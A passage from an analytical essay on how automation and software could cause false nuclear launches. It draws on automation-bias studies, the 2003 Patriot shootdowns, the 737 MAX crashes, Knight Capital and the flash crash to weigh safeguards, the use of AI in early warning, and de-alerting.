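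Professional pilots make these errors too, not only laboratory students with little to lose. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though this correlation does not show that the feeling caused the checking. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected signs that had never appeared. A crew may therefore sincerely but wrongly report that it has confirmed a warning.

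How much people trust AI depends partly on how much they know about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a military identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore, in principle, worsen an operator's judgement by teaching them just enough to become overconfident.

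Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm and when to doubt it than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. This encouraging result counts against the idea that military habits of obedience make officers defer to machines, but the evidence is limited. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, no participant was under attack, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from the kind of person who enters West Point.

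Kahn and colleagues also cite an earlier review, which found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Better software could thus weaken the human check on it. For example, if officers face 100 false alarms a year and wrongly accept 1 in 10,000, they accept one per century on average. If improved software produces only one false alarm a year, but officers who are out of practice accept 1 in 100, they still accept one per century. These numbers are invented, but the frequent possible threats in 1979 and 1980 may partly explain why American officers were so quick to doubt the serious alarms.

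### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. According to Hawley, the engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American missile-defence system of the 1970s designed to counter the opening salvo of a nuclear war. That setting justified letting the computer fire without approval. Patriot, however, operated among many friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, the Army came to rely on that mode while reducing the crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper but persuaded nobody.

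Just before midnight GMT on March 22, 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no answer because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the airmen did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could reach their headquarters only by radio through another battery. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

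The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered every type in the world, not just those that Iraq might have. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after the classification. Both figures could be right if the three minutes include the interceptor's flight and the time before the crew had to decide.

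Commanders then wanted a second check before any shot. Some units left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made them ready. This arrangement failed on April 2 near Karbala, Iraq. A battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the battalion's command centre. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also identified a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary, in which the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

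The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. According to the Post's summary, the centre instead ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's version is more specific, and *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television reporter's investigation, supports it. Hawley traces the false missile to radar interference. The interceptor searched for a target that did not exist, found the jet, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

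The batteries' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they used the same kind of radar and software. Pressing one tab would have given a better check by showing whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but Riggs reports that the missiles had been launched before anybody could look. A battery about 100 miles further back received orders to fire at a second Navy jet, but its officers had more time, examined the data and held fire. Some of this account comes from unnamed sources, and the battalion's data recorders were not working, so the details remain uncertain.

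*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army's board of inquiry blamed a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The board criticised training based on "rote drills" and said Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley's team found automation bias among the crews, but traced it to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

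The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that friendly aircraft made 41,000 flights during the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. The two mistaken shootdowns were rare relative to the number of flights, at about one in 20,000, but they made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units. Crews who had learned to trust the system from its general reliability were relying on the wrong measure. They needed to know how often a track that the display showed as a missile really was one.

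Automation bias explains only part of the two shootdowns. The Tornado's crew might have lived if the soldiers had been more sceptical, but the soldiers had almost no grounds for doubt. In the F/A-18 case, lack of time and an officer's misunderstanding of the mode mattered at least as much as automation bias. Horowitz and colleagues write that humans were in the loop in both cases. This fits the Tornado, whose attackers chose to fire, but not Hawley's account of the F/A-18, in which an order to get ready set off an automatic launch. A preparatory order in a nuclear system could become a launch order in the same way if software treated readiness as permission.

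The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) describes it as a step back from fully automated operation.

### Distrust of a machine that is right

People can also reject good advice from an algorithm, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Horowitz and colleagues describe experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and others in which people preferred a human forecaster even after watching an algorithm do better. After seeing a mistake, people also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person.

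According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis combat system on the cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. *Machine Failing* cites the same disaster as evidence of poorly developed software, so distrust is probably not the whole explanation. A crew can hardly be blamed for missing correct information if the display makes it hard to find.

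Operators' trust in a system can swing quickly from one extreme to the other. Riggs reports that on the day after the F/A-18 shootdown, the battery involved saw 15 missiles on its screen at once and had lost contact with the command centre. It had authority to fire but did not, because its officers no longer believed the system. The objects were probably friendly aircraft, in which case the distrust saved lives, but in a real attack it would have led to deaths.

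The same person can give a machine's advice too little weight and also rely on it too much. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. But they also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy for that task let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and left the rest to people. Such a rule would be reckless for missile warning, because the false alarm that Petrov rejected in 1983 came with the system's highest confidence rating.

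Where a country's second-strike capability is secure, it is safer for a nuclear crew to trust warnings too little than too much. Leaders who reject a true warning can still retaliate, but nobody can recall missiles launched on a false one.

### The case against relying on people

The main example here is the Ukrainian airliner that an Iranian air-defence crew shot down near Tehran in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. The United States had just killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and Iran had fired missiles at American positions in Iraq. Bläsius and Siekmann think that the crew gave these events too much weight, and that a machine using the size of the radar echo and the flight plans might have decided better.

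This is plausible but far from certain. Iran's civil aviation authority later reported that the crew had failed to realign its radar after moving it, which made the airliner appear to come from the wrong direction. A computer using the same radar would have had the same error, and might have rejected the matching flight plan because of it. The Tornado was also shot down after a computer, which cannot fear an attack, classified it by its flight path.

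Whether a person or a machine does better depends on where the decisive evidence is. A machine can use evidence in the sensor data, such as the echo's size, without being swayed by fear. But a machine that works only from sensor readings cannot use outside evidence, such as Petrov's belief that nobody would start a war with five missiles. Giving the machine political information would not clearly solve this, because that information is as uncertain as the sensor data. It would also expose the machine to the mistake that the Iranian crew made.

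### When a veto is real

A human veto is real if the person's answer depends on whether the machine is right. Let $d$ be the chance that a person refuses a wrong recommendation, and $w$ the chance that they refuse a correct one. The difference, $d-w$, measures what the veto adds. It is zero for someone who approves everything or refuses at random. The students in Skitka's study refused about 35% of the wrong recommendations and failed to act correctly on about 6% of the right ones, so their veto was real but weak, with a difference of 29 percentage points.

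On the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine of the 1980s, the operator's veto had become a formality. The machine often halted with an obscure error message, and the operator had to press P to proceed. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) explains that operators got used to pressing the key because the messages seldom meant anything. Six patients received overdoses, and three died. Frequent false alarms at NORAD had the opposite effect. They encouraged people to dismiss warnings, and a routine is much safer when the habitual response is to do nothing.

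Some human vetoes exist only on paper. Hawley complains that officials consider the requirement for human control of Patriot met even if it means little more than "a warm body" at the controls, and argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Orders and penalties can have the same effect as poor training. Bläsius and Siekmann note that regulations required Petrov to pass on the 1983 warning as genuine, so he had to break the rules to veto it.

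The American officers of 1979 and 1980 had a real veto because they could check separate sensor data and had several minutes to do so. A president has much greater legal power to refuse, but receives the information through such officers. If they have already accepted a false warning, the president has little reason to doubt it except a judgement that an attack makes no political sense, and in a severe crisis an attack might seem to make sense.

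## How far the comparison with aircraft holds

The 737 MAX crashes are a useful warning about nuclear response software only if such software shares the features that made the crashes possible. Nuclear systems clearly have some of these features. They lack others, and secrecy makes it hard to tell whether they have the rest.

### What the two have in common

The aircraft comparison holds best where bad data led to action. MCAS pushed the nose down because of a single false sensor reading, and one faulty chip led American bomber crews to start their engines in June 1980. However, the American officers checked the other sensors, which MCAS did not do.

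The comparison also holds for missing information. In the Belfer Center's *How to Deal with Increasingly Complex Safety-Critical Technologies* (2019), Najmedin Meshkati and Sébastien Philippe compare the 737 MAX with the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. In both cases, no indicator pointed operators to the cause of the malfunction, so they tried to match what they saw to the emergencies they had trained for. NORAD's staff had much the same problem in 1980, when nothing showed them the false numbers they were sending out.

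The MAX pilots also did not know how much authority the software had. The closest military example is the officer near Karbala who, in Hawley's account, ordered Patriot launchers to be ready without realising that the batteries would then fire automatically. But Patriot is not a nuclear weapon, and there is no public case of a nuclear crew misunderstanding its software in this way.

In both settings, time is short and designers are under pressure. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. Nuclear planners want speed, and Bläsius and Siekmann expect states to move towards automatic systems because there is too little time for human analysis.

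The similarity is weakest for the most distinctive feature of the crashes, MCAS's repeated restarting after the pilots had corrected it. The false warning of June 3, 1980 did come back three days later, but only because NORAD was running the same equipment again to find the fault. Nothing public suggests that any nuclear software restarts an action that people have stopped, although a launch would have to happen only once to be disastrous.

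### Differences that lower the nuclear risk

The most important difference between the two cases is probably that an airliner cannot stop in mid-air, while a missile stays in its silo if the response software does nothing. After the Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, they still had to fly an aircraft that was badly out of balance.

Military planners, however, do not see doing nothing as entirely safe. Horowitz and colleagues describe an "always-never dilemma", in which nuclear forces must always be ready to launch at a moment's notice but must never launch by accident or without authority. They report that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm. A government with that fear might build a system that acts when communications fail, as Perimeter does when it loses its link to the General Staff. Whether doing nothing is safe therefore depends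 on how the system is designed.

A launch normally also needs people to act. Nobody had to approve an MCAS command, whereas the American launch sequence needs the president, the war room officers and the missile crews. This lowers the risk, though by less than one might expect from the number of people involved. Officers and crews check whether a launch order is genuine, so they would stop a forged one. But they have no way to check the warning behind the order, so they would carry out a genuine order given in response to a false warning.

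Automation has also shortened some of the later steps. Horowitz and colleagues cite reports that the United States and Russia can each retarget their missiles in ten seconds. Russian missiles reportedly return to their wartime targets automatically if they take off without a flight plan. In tightly coupled systems like these, one action leads directly to the next, and people have little opportunity to step in.

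Warning systems also combine different kinds of sensor, whereas MCAS relied on one. Sunlight on clouds or a rising moon should therefore not cause false alarms in both satellites and radars. Combining sensors gives less protection when the object is a harmless rocket, because both would correctly detect it, or when the warning is of a missile from a nearby submarine, because there might be no time to wait for the second sensor.

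### Differences that raise it

Airliners fly so much that even very rare faults eventually show up. The weakness behind the Qantas dives appeared once in more than 28 million flight hours. A single launch system running day and night runs for about 8,800 hours a year, so it would need about 3,200 years to match that experience. The launch software would spend nearly all of those hours waiting rather than responding to a real attack.

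The best reply is that much of a nuclear command system is used regularly. Warning crews assess real signals every day, and exercises test how orders travel. Leveson would add that designers kept software out of the most critical functions, so there was less of it to test. But this reply applies much more to software that reports a warning or carries a message than to software that would start a response.

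Experience also helps only if people share it. Meshkati and Philippe note that operators at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had recovered from a stuck valve 18 months before a similar fault led to the accident at Three Mile Island. Neither the regulator nor the manufacturer warned other plants. They make the same complaint about the 737 MAX, because one crew had regained control of an aircraft that crashed on its next flight. This criticism is a little unfair, since regulators had only one night to react. The reactor example is more relevant to nuclear forces, whose secrecy makes it hard for rival states to learn from each other's near misses.

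Aircraft in ordinary service also have no opponent, whereas in nuclear command the adversary always "gets a vote", as the Nautilus Institute's *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* puts it. An enemy can jam radars, break into computers and cut communications at the same time, so failures that would be independent in peacetime may occur together.

A rival state, however, has a strong reason not to make its opponent believe it is under nuclear attack, since the rival would be the target of the response. It might still blind the opponent's satellites for another purpose, which the opponent could mistake for the start of a first strike. Other attackers may be less careful. According to Marischka, Bläsius suggests that non-state groups, or even individuals, could increasingly be able to set off an escalation with cyberattacks.

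### Automated trading as a closer case

Trading software resembles nuclear response software in some ways that flight software does not. A firm can disconnect a trading program without the danger of disconnecting flight software in midair. Each order is a separate act, and competitors may react to it within milliseconds. Two well-documented failures show how much these features help.

| | Flash crash, May 6, 2010 | Knight Capital, August 1, 2012 |
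|---|---|---|
| What started it | A fund's automated sale of $4.1 billion in futures | Old code on one of a broker's eight servers |
| Duration | About half an hour | About 45 minutes |
| Loss | About $1 trillion in share values, mostly temporary | More than $460 million, permanent |
| What stopped the failure | An automatic five-second pause, followed by a recovery | The firm stopped sending orders |

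Knight Capital was an American broker, and one of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US markets regulator traced the failure in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not test the function again.
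3. In July 2012 a technician installed new code that reused Power Peg's activation signal. The technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
4. On August 1, orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept on trading after it had filled the orders.

The 212 customer orders led to four million trades, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight was making nearly 1,500 trades a second and losing about $10 million a minute.

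People had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error, but the e-mails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed unusually large positions as soon as trading began. They looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

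Knight had no automatic stop for this program and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its staff noticed the problem early and had a safe way to end it, so they spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the fault and deciding what to do. A safe off switch therefore gives little protection if the people in charge want to understand the fault before they use it, especially when the software acts unless somebody stops it.

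Knight had also had a smaller accident that resembles NORAD's false alarm of 1979. In October 2011 it used test data in a weekend exercise, and one of its trading desks was still quoting prices from it on Monday morning. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only that problem without asking what else could send out wrong orders.

### The flash crash and the idea of a flash war

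The flash crash involved the whole market. According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), a large fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to an index of major American companies at 2:32 p.m. in New York. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Heavier trading therefore made the program sell faster, and its own sales added to the volume.

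Whether such a loop dies down depends on how many trades each sale sets off. Let $B$ be the ordinary volume per minute, and suppose that each contract the program sells leads to $m$ trades. The volume in minute $t$ is then

$$V_t = B + 0.09\,m\,V_{t-1}.$$

If $m$ is 5, volume levels off at about 1.8 times the ordinary amount. If $m$ is above about 11, volume keeps growing until something interrupts it. These values are illustrations, not estimates of what happened that day.

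By 2:45 buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The chairman of the exchange's parent company told the US Senate that the price then fell 12.75 points, or about 1%, in roughly half a second (Duffy 2010). This triggered an automatic five-second pause, during which traders could enter or cancel orders but no trades went through. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the futures were nearly back to where they had been. In the meantime, more than 20,000 trades in other securities had gone through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

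*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) attributes the crash to a feedback loop between trading algorithms and warns of a "flash war", in which automated defences attack and counterattack too fast for people to step in. The market evidence only partly supports this. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as before it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites later research which found that high-speed algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The traders who usually absorb short-term sales together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the fund wanted to sell. The crash thus began when a person decided to sell a very large amount quickly in an already nervous market. By analogy, a flash war would probably need a serious initial shock as well as fast software.

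It would also be much harder to stop, because no authority can pause the forces of two rival states the way one exchange could pause trading for everybody. The pause in trading worked partly because nothing had happened to the companies themselves, so buyers soon came back. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought a five-second pause might be too short after major news. In a war, the news would include real attacks, which nobody could cancel afterwards.

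Exchanges also have more failures to learn from, and they can revise their safeguards after each one. Kirilenko and colleagues note in an article for the LSE that a similar sudden price swing hit US government bonds in October 2014.

### Three designs for response software

How many things must go wrong before a response runs past human control depends on what the software may do by itself.

| Design | What has to go wrong together | Public evidence |
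|---|---|---|
| It only recommends | A false warning lasts until the decision, officers accept it, and a leader orders a launch | Documented |
| It prepares forces unless stopped | A false warning starts the preparation, nobody cancels it in time, and a further error or an enemy reaction follows | Documented for alerting leaders, but not for readying nuclear launchers |
| It can release weapons once activated | People switch it on, false signals meet its conditions, and nobody stops it in time | Documented for missile defence; disputed for nuclear weapons |

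Software that only recommends cannot launch anything, so the danger is that a person approves its mistake. A documented example of such software is the Soviet program VRYAN, which Horowitz and colleagues say was meant to show leaders when they would need to strike first to stop the United States gaining decisive superiority. A warning display can also come close to a recommendation. Petrov's screen showed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had measured only a flash. Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at fifty-fifty.

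If software prepares forces unless someone stops it, and supervisors react too slowly, the forces will be ready but will not have fired. A launch still takes another mistake, like the one near Karbala. The bomber alert of June 1980 worked similarly, except that a duty officer with standing orders acted in place of the software. The Russian warning system raises the threat level and alerts leaders by itself, but there is no public proof that software in any country readies nuclear launchers without a human order.

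Software that can release weapons is different because people make their last required decision when they switch it on. Patriot's automatic mode works this way. Perimeter would too if it had the automatic trigger Korobushin described, but the evidence favours a version in which people took the last step. No nuclear system is known to work this way.

A requirement for several failures at once can look safer than it is. Suppose that a mistaken release needs three failures, each present 1% of the time. If they are independent, all three coincide one time in a million. Now suppose that severe crises take up 1% of the time, and that each failure has a 50% chance of being present in a crisis and a 0.5% chance otherwise. Each is still present about 1% of the time overall, but the chance of finding all three together is

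$$0.01\times0.5^3+0.99\times0.005^3\approx0.00125,$$

or one in 800. The numbers are invented, but a crisis would link Perimeter's conditions in much the same way.

### Alarming the other side

Software could help start a nuclear war without launching a nuclear weapon. If it puts bombers on alert or disperses mobile missiles after a false warning, the other side will see real preparations. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state getting ready to strike first can look much like one getting ready to launch under attack. The other side might then raise its own readiness, which would seem to confirm the original warning.

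Missile defence could have a similar effect, because the other side's satellites might mistake the heat of a climbing interceptor for that of an attacking missile.

Even without automation, several incidents during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 could have alarmed the Soviet Union. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* traces such risks to incomplete information, inappropriate actions by subordinates and missteps. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) lists two examples. An American base in California fired an unarmed test missile while crews were arming the other missiles there with nuclear warheads, and senior leaders did not know about it. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace because the northern lights kept its pilot from navigating by the stars. Soviet fighters took off to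 intercept it, and American fighters armed only with nuclear weapons went to escort it home. Soviet commanders could have mistaken the flight for reconnaissance before an attack.

The feedback in such a crisis can be described in the same way as the trading loop. Suppose that a false alarm raises one state's alert level by $e$. Its rival responds with a fraction $b$ of any increase it sees, and the first state answers with a fraction $a$ of the rival's increase. If $ab$ is less than 1, the first state's alert level eventually rises by

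$$e\,(1+ab+(ab)^2+\cdots)=\frac{e}{1-ab}.$$

If both fractions are 0.5, the reactions add only a third to the original increase. If both are 0.9, the total is more than five times the original increase. If their product, $ab$, reaches 1, the alerts keep rising until somebody breaks the loop.

Judging by past cases, the reactions are usually weak in peacetime. The Soviet Union is not known to have put its nuclear forces on alert in response to the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The reaction was probably stronger in 1983, when Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because of a NATO exercise. Automation could make matters worse by shortening each round, which leaves people less time to find the original error. It can also set the size of the reaction in advance, whereas an officer who sees a puzzling alert on the other side can decide to wait.

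Cyberattacks might be the fastest version of this loop. Marischka quotes Bläsius's warning that AI systems could copy and intensify each other's attacks, and that cyberweapons, unlike most weapons, do not run out. Bläsius acknowledges that current systems may not yet be able to do this. A slower version takes years, when one state speeds up its weapons or decisions and its rival responds by adopting a riskier doctrine.

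The indirect path is a more plausible danger than an automatic nuclear launch because it needs fewer failures. It can occur even when people on both sides still control the final decision, since they may act on real preparations that they have misunderstood. The fully automated form of this path remains hypothetical, because there is no public evidence that two nuclear states have software that raises the alert level of their forces in response to each other.

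## Safeguards: engineering, alert posture and rules

A false warning can start a war only if software or people act on it. Engineers can restrict what the software does, and governments can change how quickly their forces can fire and which decisions they leave to machines. These measures can make a mistaken launch less likely, but most also tend to make an intended launch slower or less certain.

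### Software that stops when in doubt

Railway engineers build signals that turn red if a wire breaks. Response software can follow the same rule and do nothing when it loses power, a connection or sensible data. This would prevent the failure that people fear from the Soviet Perimeter system, in which a broken link counts as a sign that the leaders are dead. But an enemy could then prevent retaliation by cutting the link, which is what the Soviet designers feared. A state that adopts the rule has to spend more on links that survive an attack, or let commanders in protected posts decide.

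Permission to fire can also be set to expire. In Leveson's interceptor example, a delayed "Fire Enable" message arrived after the message cancelling it and left the launch station ready to fire. If the permission lapsed after a minute unless the fire-control computer renewed it, the error would last no more than a minute. This safeguard has a drawback too, since an enemy who jams the renewals disables the defence.

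When Boeing repaired MCAS, its flight-control software, it limited the software to pushing the nose down once per false reading. Designers of response software could set similar limits, for example by letting it wake officers and open a conference call but not order bomber crews to start their engines. They would still have to work out the combined effect of several small permitted actions. Boeing's staff had skipped that step when they judged repeated MCAS activations to be no worse than a single one.

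Requiring a second sensor to confirm a warning has a cost that is easy to calculate. Suppose that each sensor detects 99% of real attacks and raises an alarm for 1 in 100,000 harmless signals, and that their errors are independent. Software that acts only when two sensors agree would mistake a harmless signal for an attack one time in ten billion, but it would miss about 2% of real attacks instead of 1%. A third sensor, with a rule that any two must agree, removes most of that cost. The chance of detecting an attack becomes

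$$3(0.99)^2-2(0.99)^3\approx0.9997,$$

while mistakes stay at about three in ten billion. The state has to pay for a third kind of sensor and wait for the slower ones, which in Blair's timetable means waiting for radar until ten to fifteen minutes after the Russian launch. Voting also does nothing about a harmless rocket, which every sensor would correctly detect.

Engineers can also leave out any cable or radio link between the warning computers and the launch equipment, so that a person has to carry the message across. Leveson counts this separation, called an air gap, among the few security techniques that have been highly successful. It slows the message down, and the person may faithfully carry a false one. Malware can also cross the gap, as when the Stuxnet computer worm reached Iranian centrifuge controllers that had no internet connection, probably on USB sticks. According to Leveson,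 the worm made the controllers register the centrifuges as turning too slowly, so the controllers kept speeding them up until the machines wore out.

She concludes that designers should expect enemies to get in and build systems in which they can do no harm. An operator might send a launch command by accident or because an intruder tricked them into it. Engineers usually treat the accident as a safety problem and the trick as a security problem, but one well-placed barrier could stop both.

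### What warhead designers did

Leveson cites the protection against accidental detonation in American nuclear warheads as a model of good practice. She attributes this protection to simple mechanical parts and three principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

Isolation means that a barrier keeps stray electricity, such as lightning or a short circuit in the aircraft, away from the parts that fire the detonators. Power must still get through when the weapon is meant to explode, so the barrier has a switch that opens the path only after it receives a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. This principle is called incompatibility. A typical signal is a sequence of 24 pulses of two kinds, which random pulses would match about once in 17 million tries ($2^{24}$). The switch locks itself after a wrong pulse.

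Inoperability covers accidents violent enough to destroy the barrier. Designers choose a part that the weapon needs in order to explode, such as the capacitor that stores the firing charge, and make sure it fails before the barrier does. In a fire, the capacitor stops working while the barrier is still intact, so the weapon can no longer fire its detonators by the time stray power could get through.

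These principles cannot fully explain the good record. Leveson mentions the accidents at Palomares in Spain (1966) and Thule in Greenland (1968), in which American bombers crashed with hydrogen bombs on board and no nuclear explosion followed. The full scheme entered service only in the late 1970s, so older safety devices protected those bombs, perhaps with some luck.

The scheme also protects against accidents but not against launch orders. If a president launches missiles because of a false warning, the warheads receive the right signals and explode as designed.

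Designers could apply the first two principles, isolation and incompatibility, to response software fairly easily. An air gap is a form of isolation. Before June 1980, NORAD's line tests looked so much like real warnings that one faulty chip could turn a test message into a false warning of attack. If the two kinds of message had been incompatible, with entirely different formats, a few wrong digits could not have done this.

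Inoperability is much harder to transfer from warheads to launch systems. A warhead can be designed to disable itself in a fire because the loss of one weapon hardly matters. A launch system that disabled itself under extreme conditions would do so in a nuclear war, the one event for which the state built it. Engineering cannot remove this conflict, so a government has to choose whether it fears more a system that shuts down when it is needed or one that keeps running when it should not.

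Leveson also wants engineers to use hardware wherever they can vouch for it better than for software. People can examine a simple device completely. For example, a technician could try all 1,024 settings of a lock with ten two-way switches. A program with only 100 yes-or-no variables has about $10^{30}$ possible states, far too many to test. But hardware is slow to change. Airbus could repair most of its A320s within days because the fault was in software, whereas replacing a faulty switch in every missile silo would take far longer. Hardware can also reliably carry out a requirement that is wrong.

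### Whether to let artificial intelligence in

Leveson would ban artificial intelligence from nuclear command, including early warning. She argues that engineers should be able to justify their confidence in a critical system before anybody relies on it, and she sees no way to do this for AI now or in the foreseeable future. She also thinks that AI is unnecessary in almost all cases, and that people choose it because it is "sexy" and they expect miracles.

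Horowitz and colleagues reply that automation has already made airliners and nuclear power plants safer. They argue that automation, used well in nuclear operations, could process information faster, prevent some accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, similarly argues that AI could reduce human bias and false alarms in early warning by processing data more accurately. Chatham House also thinks AI could give leaders more time, but it distinguishes rules-based programs, which give the same answer to the same data every time, from neural networks, whose output people may be unable to explain or reproduce.

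The comparison with airliners is too favorable to nuclear response software, which never gets that much practice. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues judged machine learning too immature to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control, partly because attackers can corrupt the data from which it learns. AI has become far more capable since then, but their concern that an enemy might deliberately fool the system remains.

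In practice, Leveson has probably lost the argument over warning systems. The Observer Research Foundation reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, in which the United States, China and Russia all emphasise AI's role in supporting command decisions in their statements. So it may be more useful to ask what authority the AI gets.

One cautious design would use AI only to look for harmless explanations for an alarm. The existing sensors and rules would issue the warning, and the AI would show officers any evidence of a harmless cause, such as sunlight on clouds. Its mistakes would then result in a delayed or missed warning, which a state with a secure second strike can survive.

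Even this design could mislead people. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 1% of serious alarms are real, and that the AI explains away 90% of the false ones and, by mistake, 1% of the real ones. The chance that an alarm is real when the AI has found no explanation for it is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.99}{0.01\times0.99+0.99\times0.10}\approx9\%.$$

When the AI cannot explain an alarm, a real attack is about nine times more likely than it seemed before the AI checked, but a false alarm is still ten times more likely than an attack. Officers who have for years watched the AI explain nearly every alarm might well treat an unexplained one as proof of an attack. Training would have to address this directly. An enemy planning a real attack would also have a reason to trick the AI into explaining away the alarm.

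### Ending launch on warning

A government can also remove the deadline for deciding whether to launch by planning never to launch before warheads have landed. A false alarm can then end without causing a launch. In the United States, a presidential order would be enough to start this change. The armed forces would then have to take the option of launching before impact out of the war plans, as Odom had advised, and practise retaliating after an attack.

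The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the official statement of nuclear policy, describes American forces as "postured to withstand an initial attack", so the president could wait before responding. *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review*, from the science advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, welcomes this but objects that the whole force is still set up so that the president could have about ten minutes to decide.

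The military objection to waiting is that silos cannot move and any rival knows where they are. A state that promises to wait might lose most of its silo missiles, and a rival who believes the promise has more reason to attack. The reply is that the United States doesn't need those missiles to retaliate. In 2025 it had 400 silo missiles with one warhead each, while its submarines carried more than twice as many warheads. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each silo would use 800 to destroy 400 and would still face the submarines, which makes the attack a bad trade whether or not the silo missiles are launched in time.

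This reply depends on the submarines staying hidden. Horowitz and colleagues point out that machine learning could help a state find mobile missiles and submarines, and that uncrewed vessels might shadow submarines. They add that a disarming strike would require tracking all the targets in real time, which is very difficult. If submarines ever became easy to find, the case for waiting would be much weaker.

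The case for waiting rather than launching on warning is already weaker for Russia. Russia keeps more of its force on land, and its leaders may have only seven or eight minutes of warning of a submarine missile. But such a short warning makes launch on warning least trustworthy there, because it leaves almost no time to find an error. Soviet planners also expected the few mobile launchers that survived an attack to do enormous damage, which suggests that waiting was less hopeless than it sounds.

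The measure is cheap and needs no treaty. But the missiles, crews and codes stay as they are, so a rival cannot check that the plans have changed, and a frightened president could still order a launch.

### Lowering alert levels

De-alerting adds a physical step that takes hours or days before a missile can be launched. Crews might store the warheads apart from the missiles, remove a part the missile needs, or lock a switch inside the silo. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with 450 older Minuteman missiles that were due for retirement. Britain has kept its missile submarines at several days' notice to fire since the late 1990s. For decades China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, but the Pentagon believes it is now moving towards launch on warning.

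The benefit is large even for a short delay. Take the earlier invented example in which one serious alarm a year is hard to explain and needs 11 minutes on average. If leaders have ten minutes, about 0.4 alarms a year are still unresolved when time runs out. If they have an hour, the figure is

$$e^{-60/11}\approx0.004,$$

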